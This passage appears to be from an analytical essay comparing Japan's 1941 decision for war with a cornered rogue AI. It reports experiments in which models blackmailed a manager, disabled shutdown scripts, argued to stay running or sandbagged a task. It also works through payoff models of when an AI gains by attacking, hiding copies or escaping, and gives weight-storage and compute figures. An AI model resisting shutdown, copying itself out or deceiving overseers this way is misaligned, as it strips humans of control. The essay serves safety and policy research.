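- **Proposal A**, which Hull received on 7 November, promised to withdraw troops from China and Indochina after a peace treaty with the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek. Some would stay in parts of China for a "suitable period", which the Japanese informally put at about 25 years. Japan would also decide for itself what its alliance with Germany and Italy required. Hull rejected the offer because the withdrawal was too vague and he disagreed with Japan's terms on trade.
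- **Proposal B**, which followed on 20 November, left the troops in China out altogether. Japan would leave southern Indochina immediately and the north after a peace settlement. America would supply oil, resume trade, help Japan obtain raw materials from the Dutch East Indies and stay out of its negotiations with China. Hull thought that accepting would be "virtually a surrender".

American officials then drafted a temporary agreement, the *modus vivendi*. Admiral Stark, the chief of naval operations, and General Gerow, the army's head of war planning, supported one. Gerow argued that even a temporary peace would give America time to complete its defences in the Philippines. When Hull met the service secretaries on 25 November, the general view was in favour of adopting it. But Chiang protested bitterly, and Churchill sent a cable supporting him. Hull decided that the slight chance of Japan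 accepting was not worth the damage to Chinese morale. Roosevelt agreed, and the reply of 26 November left out the temporary agreement.

Record thinks American pressure failed partly because Washington refused to make even a temporary concession. He notes that Nomura, the Japanese ambassador, had suggested returning to the position before Japan moved into southern Indochina and America embargoed oil. That would have eased the fuel shortage behind Japan's deadline without requiring it to leave China. Japan could also still have stopped the attack, since its carriers had orders to return if the governments reached a settlement. But Gerow wanted to delay war so that America could grow stronger, and Tokyo might have refused a delay for that reason.

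A face-saving exit lets leaders retreat without admitting defeat to the people whose support they need. Japan's army badly needed one. Hotta says it could not openly offer to withdraw in exchange for an end to the sanctions, and that the military relied on civilians such as Konoye to find a diplomatic breakthrough. Such an exit might have let the generals accept a retreat they could not propose themselves, even though it would not have changed the balance of ships or oil.

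### Whether an AI would find it easier to back down

An AI seems to lack everything that made retreat so hard for Japan. It has no public to face, no army and navy competing for funds, no casualties to justify and no junior officers to fear. A single system would have no internal rival to hide its doubts from, as the navy hid its doubts from the army. It would also have no reason to think, as Nagano did, that surrender was worse than defeat. If attacking would leave it worse off, it should submit or bargain. If this is right, an AI is less likely than Japan to attack when cornered, and denial is more effective because enough pressure makes the AI surrender.

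The conclusion is too strong even if an AI has no internal politics. Goldstein sets aside leaders' personal motives and competition between interest groups, and still finds that war between AIs and humans is a serious danger. His causes of war, such as disagreement about who would win, can arise between two completely unified sides.

Domestic politics also slowed Japan down. The Emperor personally opposed war with America, and Record credits him with delaying the decision by six weeks. Morton says Konoye won a six-week reprieve after the September conference, which is quite possibly the same delay. When Tojo took over in October, the Emperor told him to reconsider Japan's policy without regard to the September decision. Hotta says Tojo first tried to avert the war when he became prime minister. None of this prevented the war, but it gave Washington several more weeks to make an offer. A unified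 AI that decided to attack would have nobody to persuade and no colleague who might make it reconsider. The lack of internal politics therefore removes a restraint as well as a source of pressure.

The humans would still have domestic politics. Chiang's protest helped to block the temporary agreement in 1941, and a government that offered terms to a rogue AI might face similar protests from allies, voters or the AI's victims. Goldstein warns that leaders might also make AI a scapegoat for lost jobs. He compares this to the 1982 Falklands War, which some think Argentina fought partly to distract people from problems at home. A human leader might therefore need a way to back down without losing face, even if the AI did not.

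#### An AI made of many agents

An AI might have factions too. Goldstein's analysis covers a single powerful system, a swarm of identical agents, and a union or corporation of different AIs. Identical agents with the same goal would have little reason to compete for budgets, but agents from different developers, or with different tasks, might disagree about whether to fight. Some might gain from a conflict that would ruin the others.

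Goldstein suggests building AIs with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to act together. That should make a coordinated attack less likely, and might let humans make a deal with some of the agents. But a deal with some would not bind the rest, and an aggressive minority could start a fight that most agents did not want, much as *gekokujō* let junior officers push their commanders. Denial would also be harder, because cutting off one group's compute might leave another running.

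#### Attachment to a goal

An AI can find surrender unacceptable without having any pride. If it has a goal it can achieve only while it is running, shutdown ends its work on that goal, and retraining may replace the goal.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes this precise. An agent can leave an off-button alone, press it, or try to stop others from pressing it. Suppose the chance of shutdown is *g* if the agent does nothing and a smaller number *f* if it interferes. In the simplest case, let *U* be how much the agent values what it expects to happen if it keeps running, and *P* how much it values what it expects after shutdown. By interfering, it gains

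(g − f) × (U − P)

This gain is positive whenever *U* is greater than *P*, even slightly. For example, it is 4 when *U* = 10, *P* = 0, *g* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1. An agent that preferred shutdown would instead press the button itself. Thornley proves the result for a broader class of agents, given some assumptions about consistent preferences. He also assumes that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

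That last assumption is open to dispute, because an AI could have learned to dislike interfering with human decisions. If it disliked interference by an amount *c*, it would interfere only when the gain exceeded *c*. In the example, it would leave the button alone if *c* were 5.

Thorstad makes a related objection to the common argument that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself. Staying switched on may help with one goal but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want, so whether the AI resists shutdown depends on all its goals and how it weighs them. The objection shows that resistance is not inevitable, but it is less reassuring about an AI that has already gone rogue.

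Attachment to a goal can make shutdown hard for an AI to accept, as dishonour made surrender hard to accept in Japan. But shutdown is less of a loss if someone else will carry on the AI's work or the AI can resume it later. Someone who regards surrender itself as the loss is much harder to compensate.

### Experiments on models facing shutdown

The best-known test of how current language models react to a threat of shutdown is part of a study of "agentic misalignment" that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. The term refers to harmful actions that a model takes to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model worked as an email agent for a fictional company, with access to sensitive data and no human checking its messages. It could learn from the emails that a manager planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair.

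The Decoder reports that in a text-only version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta reached 80 percent. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers took the similar results across developers as evidence that the risk was more fundamental than a flaw in one company's model. Anthropic stressed that it had limited the models' choices.

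That limit matters a great deal for the comparison with Japan. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options and had not seen such behaviour in real use. The experiment shows that many models will use leverage when cornered, but not how often they would if they could object or negotiate. Instructions not to blackmail or leak information reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

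Critics also questioned where the motive came from. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls, who pointed to a test suggesting that the self-preservation result depended on one line of the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before it starts work. The line referred to the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals, and Walls thought the hint was fairly obvious. He also found it worrying that one line could change the outcome so much, because many real prompts will be badly written. Thezvi adds that people will routinely give models strong goals. A motive that comes from a prompt can still cause harm, but developers can remove it more easily than one that arises in training.

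The models may also have been acting out a story. An affair, an afternoon deadline and an unguarded mailbox resemble the start of a thriller, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may simply continue the plot. It could do real damage if the mailbox were real. But it might not respond to offers as an agent with a lasting goal would, so the test is a poor guide to bargaining.

A model that realises it is in a test could also distort the results in either direction, by behaving well for the examiners or by treating the consequences as imaginary. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated it "weakly plausible" that such models preserve themselves, meaning that some evidence supports this but has serious weaknesses. They leaned slightly against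 the claim that models understand their own situation, partly because the tests could not reliably separate self-knowledge from memorised text. Newer models may differ on both points. None of the 19 studies gave a strong basis for predicting how models behave outside the laboratory.

#### Tests with a shutdown script

In a second group of experiments, some models resisted shutdown even with no blackmail or manager involved. Palisade, an AI safety research group, ran early trials in which a script was due to shut the model down while it was working. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. Models resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again.

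Thorstad describes a larger test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

Clearer instructions to comply with shutdown greatly reduced resistance in two of the models, to 2 percent in o3 and zero in GPT-5. Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time, and 67 percent when the researchers clarified that shutdown came before finishing the task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

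Thorstad argues that these results say little about catastrophic risk, because they come from a single task that involved no serious harm, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He also cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models. When the team explained to three leading models that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to the next task, resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told them that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

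DeepMind's second result seems to conflict with Palisade's finding that models resisted more when they would never run again. A system trying to preserve itself should have resisted when it learned that it was about to be wiped. One likely explanation is that the original instructions were confusing. The models had been told to finish the problems, and the shutdown looked like an obstacle until someone explained that it was intended. This fits GPT-5 and o3 well but fits Grok 4 less well, because Grok 4 kept resisting after the researchers told it to comply.

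#### Newer work on self-preservation

More recent experiments test for milder forms of resistance. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model trained to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, it played a university help-desk assistant during a move to new accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but the model kept recommending that the university keep it running and cited its experience with the problem. An automated judge scored this 8 out of 10 for self-preservation. The model argued its case without refusing the request or deceiving anyone, so even a strong preference for staying on need not lead to an attack, although a request for an incident note gave it little reason to attack.

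*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model chose between "keep" and "stop" in invented scenarios, and cautions that choosing "keep" does not show that the model has any motive to survive. It also mentions newer work by Migliarini and colleagues (2026), who compare a model's judgement about replacing software when it is the existing system with its judgement when it is the replacement, and by Potter and colleagues (2026), who study cases in which models act to preserve another model. If such preservation proved common, an AI made of many agents might be more united than Japan's armed services were, and cutting off one agent could lead others to intervene.

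### What a face-saving exit would mean for an AI

An exit for Tojo had to protect his standing with the army, while an exit for an AI with a goal would have to protect the goal, or at least some chance of returning to it. Humans could promise to store the weights instead of deleting them, or to review the shutdown on a fixed date. They could also let a successor continue any harmless part of the work. In Thornley's terms, offers like these raise *P*, the value the AI puts on what happens after shutdown. If stored weights and a promised review raised *P* from 0 to 6 in the example above, the AI would gain only 1.6 by interfering, instead of 4. A fairly mild reluctance to interfere would then be enough to stop it.

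Storing weights has an advantage over giving back compute, because it would not strengthen the AI for the next dispute. The burden on humans would be small, although they would have to guard the file against theft.

The weak point is trust, because an AI that has been turned off cannot check whether anyone has kept the file or held the review. Its developers would have a strong incentive to promise a review and then forget about it. Storage would also be worth little to an AI whose goal had a deadline, or to one that expected stronger systems to have settled the matter before anyone ran it again.

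Goldstein proposes broader inducements. Property and contract rights would let AIs trade with people, so the AIs would have something to lose in a war. He also suggests political and legal rights within existing states, and even a territory for AIs. Courts that upheld such rights could make human promises more believable. But these proposals would work best before a conflict starts. Making these concessions to an AI that had already escaped might teach other systems that they can gain by escaping.

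Of these experiments, DeepMind's follow-up comes closest to testing whether an AI will take a way to back down, although it offered the models nothing in return. It suggests that some models will accept replacement if someone explains it clearly, and explaining is much easier than negotiating. This may not work on an AI with a goal of its own, because the three models had only a list of tasks to finish.

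Researchers could test whether offers reduce sabotage by running the same shutdown scenario with different outcomes for the AI, such as deletion, storage, storage with a promised review, and replacement by a system with the same goal. If sabotage became rarer as the terms improved, offers would be worth making. If the terms made no difference, the resistance would more likely be a habit or a performance.

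Such a test would need to separate bargaining from attack. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a model as resisting shutdown if it manipulates the user or refuses to comply, but also if it bargains, asks for a delay or requests a backup. This definition is reasonable for testing whether a model accepts shutdown without argument, but it would count both Nomura's request for a temporary agreement and Yamamoto's raid as resistance. A developer who trained a model never to ask for terms might make it easier to shut down, but would also lose a warning that the model objected.

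## An AI can copy itself, hide and wait

Tojo rejected holding out because he thought it would gradually impoverish Japan, and he was right. Japan could not move to where the oil was without conquering the territory, could not keep a spare copy of itself somewhere safe, and could not stop consuming resources while it waited. A rogue AI might be able to do all three. If it can, it has less reason than Japan did to gamble on an attack, but cutting off its compute also does less to defeat it.

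### How Japan tried to replace American oil

Japan tried several ways to end its dependence on foreign oil before it settled on conquest. The easiest was to stockpile, but this only postponed the shortage. The army in China and a fleet that had to train and patrol would have used up the stockpile even if Japan had fought no new enemy.

In 1937 Japan also began a programme to make oil from coal, with targets of millions of barrels a year. The plants needed steel, catalysts and high-pressure equipment, all scarce in wartime, and output fell far short of the targets. Ministers considered synthetic oil again in October 1941 as an alternative to war, but building enough plants would have taken longer than Japan's oil stocks would last.

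The most promising substitute was oil from the Dutch East Indies, which had agreed to supply about two-thirds of what Japan asked for. But the Dutch government was in exile in London and depended on Britain and America, so Japan lost its second supplier within days of losing its first. A rogue AI that rented compute from several cloud companies in one country could lose them together in the same way.

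### What copying changes

Storing an AI's weights does not require the specialised chips that run the model, so a government that controls every advanced chip in the country still does not control where the weights are stored.

A copy on an unplugged drive also uses no electricity. One copy is enough to start again, whereas Japan could not have rebuilt its navy from one surviving ship. If investigators delete 99 copies out of 100, someone can load the last one onto suitable compute and make as many more as the hardware allows.

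*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds its plan for responding to a rogue AI around this problem. It separates containment, which stops the AI from operating, from neutralisation, which removes the threat for good. Containment targets what an AI depends on, such as data centres, networks and electric power. It may leave dormant copies on devices around the world, and these could start up again if people restore normal service before neutralising the AI.

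Maintaining containment also harms the people doing it. In 1941 the embargo steadily weakened Japan, while America lost little more than some oil sales. A shutdown of networks or power would fall mainly on humans, and Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe. A stored copy would lose nothing directly, so the people imposing the shutdown might have to give up first.

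### Whether a hidden copy makes an attack less likely

In the earlier illustrative figures, an AI whose developers were slowly cutting off its compute could get 0.2 from attacking at once and 0.05 from holding out. Suppose it has a hidden copy that has a 50% chance of running again and would, if restarted, achieve half as much as a successful attack. Holding out is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the AI does better to wait.

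That comparison assumes that a failed attack would cost the AI its hidden copy. If the copy would survive, the AI could attack and still fall back on it. An attack with a 20 percent chance of success that leaves the copy's prospects unchanged when it fails is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, compared with 0.25 for waiting, so the AI does better to attack. Waiting is better only if a failed attack would reduce the value of the hidden copy from 0.25 to less than about 0.06, perhaps because alarmed governments would search for it far more thoroughly.

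Copying removes the deadline that drove Japan, but it can also make a gamble less risky. An AI that nobody suspects has the most to lose by attacking, because the attack would start a search that might otherwise never happen, while an AI that people are already hunting as hard as they can has much less to lose. The usual claim that an AI with backups will be patient is therefore most convincing when the AI is still undetected.

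### What it takes to store and run a copy

Developers of the leading closed models do not publish the size of their weights, but a model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers), stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. That fits on an ordinary external hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in a little over two hours.

Running the model is much harder. The chips normally have to hold all the weights in their own fast memory, with room left for the working data of each task. One terabyte of weights would fill at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips could also hold them, with about 128 gigabytes left for working data. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would halve the space needed for the weights, at some loss of quality. A server of this kind costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and belongs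 in a data centre, so running even one instance takes equipment that most people do not own.

Resource denial is therefore still partly effective, even though it cannot destroy a file. A stored copy also cannot start itself, so a person or a running program has to load it. An AI that plans to wait needs an accomplice or a process that survives the shutdown, and investigators can look for both. If they find whatever was supposed to restart the copy, it may never run.

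### What a dormant copy loses by waiting

A stored copy of an AI lasts, but it becomes less competitive over time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites external data that put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a leading model stored today will be no better in eight months than a model anyone can download. The developers who shut it down will have even better models by then.

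A dormant copy could quickly fall behind newer models in the skills that matter for a conflict. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the newest models after a year would handle tasks nearly six times as long as the dormant copy could. Two models that AISI tested afterwards, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded this trend. Attackers will use such models as well as defenders, so the trend does not show that networks will become safer overall. But it suggests that a copy restarted after a year would face much stronger opponents than the ones it hid from.

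While the AI waited, better chips would make it cheaper to run, and people might stop looking for it. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the AI wants. If it only needs to exist somewhere or carry out some modest project, being out of date hardly matters. If it needs to defeat human opposition, it does have limited time to act, which gives it a weaker version of Japan's reason for attacking early.

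### Whether an AI would count a copy's survival as its own

The ability to copy itself and hide gives an AI a reason to wait only if it cares what happens to its copies. An AI whose goal concerns the world, such as producing as much of something as possible, has no obvious reason to care which instance does the work, because a copy with the same weights should pursue the same goal.

*Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* gives a reason why an AI might value an exact copy of itself. An early rogue AI that wanted to build a more capable successor would have to secretly make sure the successor shared its goals. If it thought that too risky, it might instead flee and preserve itself as a means to its goals. Copying avoids this problem because the AI does not have to design a new mind. The argument applies only to an AI that can reason about its own goals and expects them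 to stay fixed.

Some other goals would make a copy nearly useless. An AI that wants to finish its current task gains nothing if another instance starts up next year with a different task. A copy of the weights alone also lacks whatever the running system has learned since its training, including its notes and plans, unless the system has saved those too.

The value of waiting also depends on how patient the AI is. In Saklakov's model, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 values a reward 100 steps away at about 37 percent of the same reward now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value is practically zero. An impatient AI would therefore gain little from a copy that might run again in the distant future, even if it regarded that copy as itself.

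An AI that does value its copies might not resist being switched off. In Thornley's terms, a hidden copy raises the value to the AI of what happens after shutdown, much as a promise to store its weights would, but the AI does not have to trust humans to preserve the copy. Its developers would see it accept shutdown calmly, and could not tell from its behaviour alone whether it had submitted or was relying on a hidden copy.

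### How well models can replicate today

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined this danger in November 2024. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes considered whether AI agents could spread beyond human control, obtain money and compute, and grow to a large population. They judged that no decisive barrier would stop future models that were capable enough, but they did not show that any model of the time could do this.

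METR has since studied agents inside the companies that build them. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that by early 2026 these agents could start a small unauthorised deployment, but that the deployment would probably fail if people actively investigated it or tried to shut it down.

The most detailed measurements come from AISI's *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues), a set of tests that divides replication into four parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining compute, installing a copy on that compute, and keeping it there. The paper concludes that the models tested posed no credible threat of replicating on their own but were improving quickly.

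On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, AISI had found two models that succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were best at obtaining money and compute, and weaker at the later stages of installing a copy and keeping access to the machine.

These scores overstate what the models could have done outside the laboratory. AISI used simplified tasks, often with simulated payment services and cloud providers. In a real attempt, a model would also have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four steps had an independent 60 percent chance of success, all four would succeed only about 13 percent of the time. But a model that could try repeatedly without being caught would not need a high success rate.

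AISI designed the tests mainly to show when a model cannot replicate, reasoning that a model that fails the component tasks probably cannot manage the whole process, but one that passes them all might still fail. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate without being told to. As of late 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

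Results from 2026 suggest that models are getting better at the later steps. Wizwand's *Autonomous replication on target-1 (citrusdrop) API model runs* lists how often models produced a replica that responded on a target machine. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 reached 33 percent. These percentages appear to exclude runs in which the model refused, and GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its 82 attempts.

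The increase from 6 to 81 percent in nine months was measured on a single target, and the listing gives no details of the machine's defences. The models also ran through their developers' online services, where they would not normally have access to their own weights. The test therefore probably measures how well the models can install a working model on another machine, and provides little evidence about whether an AI could steal its own weights from a well-guarded data centre.

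### An AI confined to one data centre

An AI's position is closest to Japan's when every copy of its weights is in one data centre. The AI then depends on a single source of supply, cannot replace what it loses and has no reserves. Operators can end the incident by cutting the power if they know where the AI is running.

An AI cannot respond if its operators cut the power without warning. If it learns of the shutdown beforehand, it has Japan's reason to act early, but probably a better option than attacking. Japan had to conquer the Dutch East Indies to keep its navy fuelled, whereas the AI only has to copy itself to a computer outside the data centre. Threatening to cut off a confined AI's power is therefore more likely to provoke an escape than a war. Operators would do well to secure the data centre's external connections before they discuss a shutdown anywhere the AI might read about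 it.

### A few hidden copies

If an AI has a few hidden copies, it has a way to hold out, and the comparison with Japan largely fails. Shutting down the known instances would leave the hidden copies intact, but it would still help, because a copy that is not running cannot plan an attack.

Japan's leaders watched their options narrow and reacted, but a dormant copy of an AI cannot notice that anyone is looking for it. If investigators find nine of ten stored copies, the tenth does not become more desperate. Only a running instance can learn of the search and decide that it must act before the last copy disappears. Investigators therefore have reason to stop the running instances first and then hunt for the stored files.

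An AI could still end up in Japan's position if one instance kept running while investigators found its stored copies. Each discovery would leave that instance with less to gain by waiting, until it was as cornered as an AI confined to one data centre. A partly successful search could then be more dangerous than no search.

### Many running copies

A large population of running copies resembles Japan more than a few stored files do, because every running copy constantly uses chips and power that the AI has to pay for or steal. A larger population can do more, but it is also easier to notice.

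*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a work of fiction, imagines about 100,000 rogue instances by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027, after a stronger model leaks. A comment on the timeline argues that the stronger model is too large for its population to grow beyond a few million. The figures are invented, but the reasoning is sound, because the hardware each instance needs limits how many can run. Denying rogue AIs hardware lowers that limit.

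Unlike Japan, such an AI could retreat by letting most of its copies stop and storing a few. It would be cornered only if it wanted something that required many running copies. Japan was in a similar position, in a sense, since it could have survived as a country without its empire, but its leaders could not accept becoming a minor power. An AI with similar ambitions might attack to keep its copies running even though its survival was not in doubt.

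#### Stopping an AI that has spread around the world

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do against an AI that had spread worldwide and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. The study considers three options that might have global reach and that one country might be able to use quickly and alone.

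The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody can be sure how much damage the pulses would do, because buildings shield the equipment inside them. A windowless building with metal siding, for example, cuts the strength of the field to a tenth. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

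Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but probably incomplete. The most practical target is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run its 13 root servers. If they shut these down, most name lookups would fail after about a day, but that might inconvenience people more than a capable AI, which does not need readable names. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find the remaining copies without using the internet.

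The remaining option is to fight the AI with other software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread across computers and use up their processing power to deny it to the rogue AI. He also describes a "hunter/killer" AI that would find copies and delete them. Neither exists, and a hunter capable enough to win might itself be hard to control. The hunter's main advantage would be compute, because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find machines and get past their defences.

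Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. His conclusion applies to this extreme case, in which the AI can function without human maintainers, and he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres. Current AI systems cannot repair a power station or replace a failed chip, so an AI that spread today would still need people to keep its machines working.

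#### Whether to cut off compute gradually

Gruetzemacher recommends escalating step by step against an AI that deliberately resists control. Responders would first monitor more closely and isolate particular systems, then segment networks and deny the AI compute. They would shut down power and other critical infrastructure only to prevent a worse disaster. Escalating gradually limits the harm to people if the threat turns out to be smaller than it seemed.

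But in the earlier calculation only a slow cutoff provoked an attack, and going slowly also gives the AI time to make more copies. Gradual escalation is safer when responders are unsure what they face or when the AI already has copies beyond their reach. If they have located every copy, going slowly has little benefit.

### Whether threats still work

An AI that can survive denial may also be harder to deter. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue that deterrence requires an opponent that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. They think a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to make decisions this way. They add that once it can replicate, manipulate information and secure its own compute or energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even physical force may lose their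 effect.

The argument that an AI is hard to deter because it can copy itself is stronger than the argument that it can't weigh consequences. An AI that plans well enough to be dangerous can presumably weigh consequences, and the models of attack discussed earlier all assume that it does. But a threat to destroy one data centre would do little to deter an AI that has copies in several others. Sanctions also work poorly against something that has no bank account in its own name and no citizens who suffer from shortages.

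Much depends on whether the AI can secure its own compute. Storing copies of itself in many places is not enough. As long as the AI runs on machines that people own, power and repair, it can still lose its ability to act, even if a copy always survives.

Gruetzemacher thinks robust infrastructure and governments that can credibly contain a rogue AI can also deter a takeover, because any system considering one would have to expect a lower chance of success. This is deterrence by denial, as opposed to deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Copying weakens denial less than it weakens punishment, because an AI with a thousand stored copies still gains nothing from an attack that fails. For the same reason, governments would gain more from finding and isolating running copies quickly than from threatening to retaliate.

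## What the cornered party knows about its remaining resources

An AI that plans to wait has to judge how long it can do so. In 1941, Japan could estimate this from its oil stocks and rate of consumption. An AI's compute usually belongs to someone else, who can withdraw it without notice, so the AI may have little idea how long it has left. This uncertainty could lead it to attack early or to keep waiting until it loses its compute.

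### What Tokyo knew about its oil

After the freeze, the Planning Board, which coordinated Japan's war economy, reviewed the country's resources. Morton writes that the board found only enough for a quick, decisive war to seize the Indies. Its president, Teiichi Suzuki, believed the blockade would cause Japan to collapse within two years and urged the government to decide on war or peace "without hesitation". Admiral Nagano told the Emperor that the navy had enough oil for the fleet to fight for a year and a half. The two figures do not conflict, because Suzuki was estimating how long the country could last under blockade and Nagano how long the fleet could fight.

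Japan held roughly 50 million barrels of oil, and its planners expected a year of war to use more than 30 million, which fits Nagano's estimate. At the conference of 5 November, Suzuki forecast that conquering the Indies would yield about 2 million barrels in the first year of war, 13 million in the second and 28 million in the third. Roughly 10 million barrels reached Japan in 1942 and about 15 million in 1943. In 1944, American attacks on tankers cut the supply to less than a quarter of the forecast. Japan got the wells working sooner than the planners had expected, but it could not keep bringing the oil home for as long as they had assumed.

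The Total War Research Institute, which the government had set up under the Planning Board in late 1940, forecast the following six months. Its studies called for an invasion of the Indies in November 1941 and surprise attacks on British and American possessions in December. The December date was nearly right, though partly because the army and navy used the studies to draw up their own strategy. The studies also wrongly assumed that Britain and America would fight from Soviet bases.

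Officials used the same shortage to argue for opposite policies. In the summer Nagano treated it as a reason to come to terms with America, while the army thought Japan had enough oil to fight. On 24 September Nagano and the army's chief of staff, General Sugiyama, signed a joint letter that listed the shortage of supplies among the reasons to decide by 15 October. Japan had somewhat less oil by then, but the navy's argument had changed more than the oil supply had.

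Japan's deadline depended on more than its oil. Nagano's year and a half of oil would have lasted until about the start of 1943, but the government meant to decide in October 1941 whether to go to war. The best season for operations was approaching, and Morton notes that missing it might have delayed Japan by many months and exposed it to a Soviet attack in Manchuria. Even a year and a half was too short for the war Admiral Yamamoto expected. Record quotes him predicting that it would last several years and exhaust Japan's material resources.

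Tokyo also did not know how much its opponent knew. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages in an operation called MAGIC, so when Hull received Proposal B, he already knew it was Japan's last offer. Japan had a fair idea of its supplies but a poor idea of almost everything else that mattered. An AI could know less than Japan did about both, but the difference would only be one of degree.

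### What an AI may not know

An AI running on a rented account may be able to see exactly how much credit it has left, but it can use that credit only if nobody intervenes. The customer can stop paying, the cloud company can close the account, and a government can order either of them to act. The AI may not know which of them could cut it off, or whether they are talking to one another. Japan, by contrast, kept its oil reserve in its own tanks, which the United States could not seize or destroy without going to war.

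An AI may not know whether anyone has discovered it, either. Investigators who find one copy have good reason to keep quiet until they have found the rest, so the days before a coordinated shutdown may seem normal to the AI. It would be in a similar position to Tokyo, which made its plans without knowing that the United States was reading its diplomatic messages through MAGIC.

The AI may also doubt that a threat is real, because developers test models with fake shutdowns. An attack in a test would achieve nothing. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that it is in a test, an attack with a 20 percent chance of success against a real threat is worth only 0.1, the same as submission in the earlier illustrative table. Frequent, realistic drills might therefore make a real shutdown less likely to provoke an attack, at least until the AI learned to tell drills from real shutdowns.

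How well models can do this is uncertain. In their review, Uuk and colleagues leaned slightly against the claim that models released up to mid-2025 understand their own situation. In more recent cases, models have thought about how people will judge their work. In a video, the podcaster Wiblin (2026) describes a model that got hold of the answer key for a task and deliberately submitted an imperfect answer, reasoning that a perfect score might give it away. That model expected someone to check its work, but it had not necessarily worked out whether the task was a test or a real job.

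### Known and uncertain deadlines

A numerical example shows why it matters whether the AI knows the date. As before, an attack is worth S × q, where S is the chance that the AI can still act and q is the chance that the attack succeeds. Suppose q starts at 0.20 and rises by 0.01 a day as the AI gathers resources.

If the AI knows that its compute will end on day 30, it should attack on that day, when its chance of success is 0.50, because waiting until then carries no risk and improves its odds every day.

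Now suppose that the cutoff could come on any day, with the same risk each day and an average wait of 30 days. Waiting one more day adds 0.01 to q but carries a one-in-thirty risk of losing everything. Waiting is worthwhile only while 0.01 is more than q/30, or while q is below 0.30. q reaches 0.30 on day 10. The AI has about a 72 percent chance of lasting that long, so the plan is worth 0.72 × 0.30, or about 0.215. With an average wait of 20 days, the limit falls to 0.20, q's starting value, so the AI should attack at once.

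| What the AI knows | Best day to attack | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The cutoff comes on day 30 | Day 30 | 0.50 |
| Constant risk, 30 days on average | Day 10 | 0.215 |
| Constant risk, 20 days on average | At once | 0.20 |

Uncertainty about the date brings the attack forward but makes it much less likely to succeed. It also makes attacking less attractive relative to submission. If humans offered terms that made submission worth 0.3, an AI facing a constant risk would accept them, whereas an AI that knew the date would do better to wait and attack on day 30.

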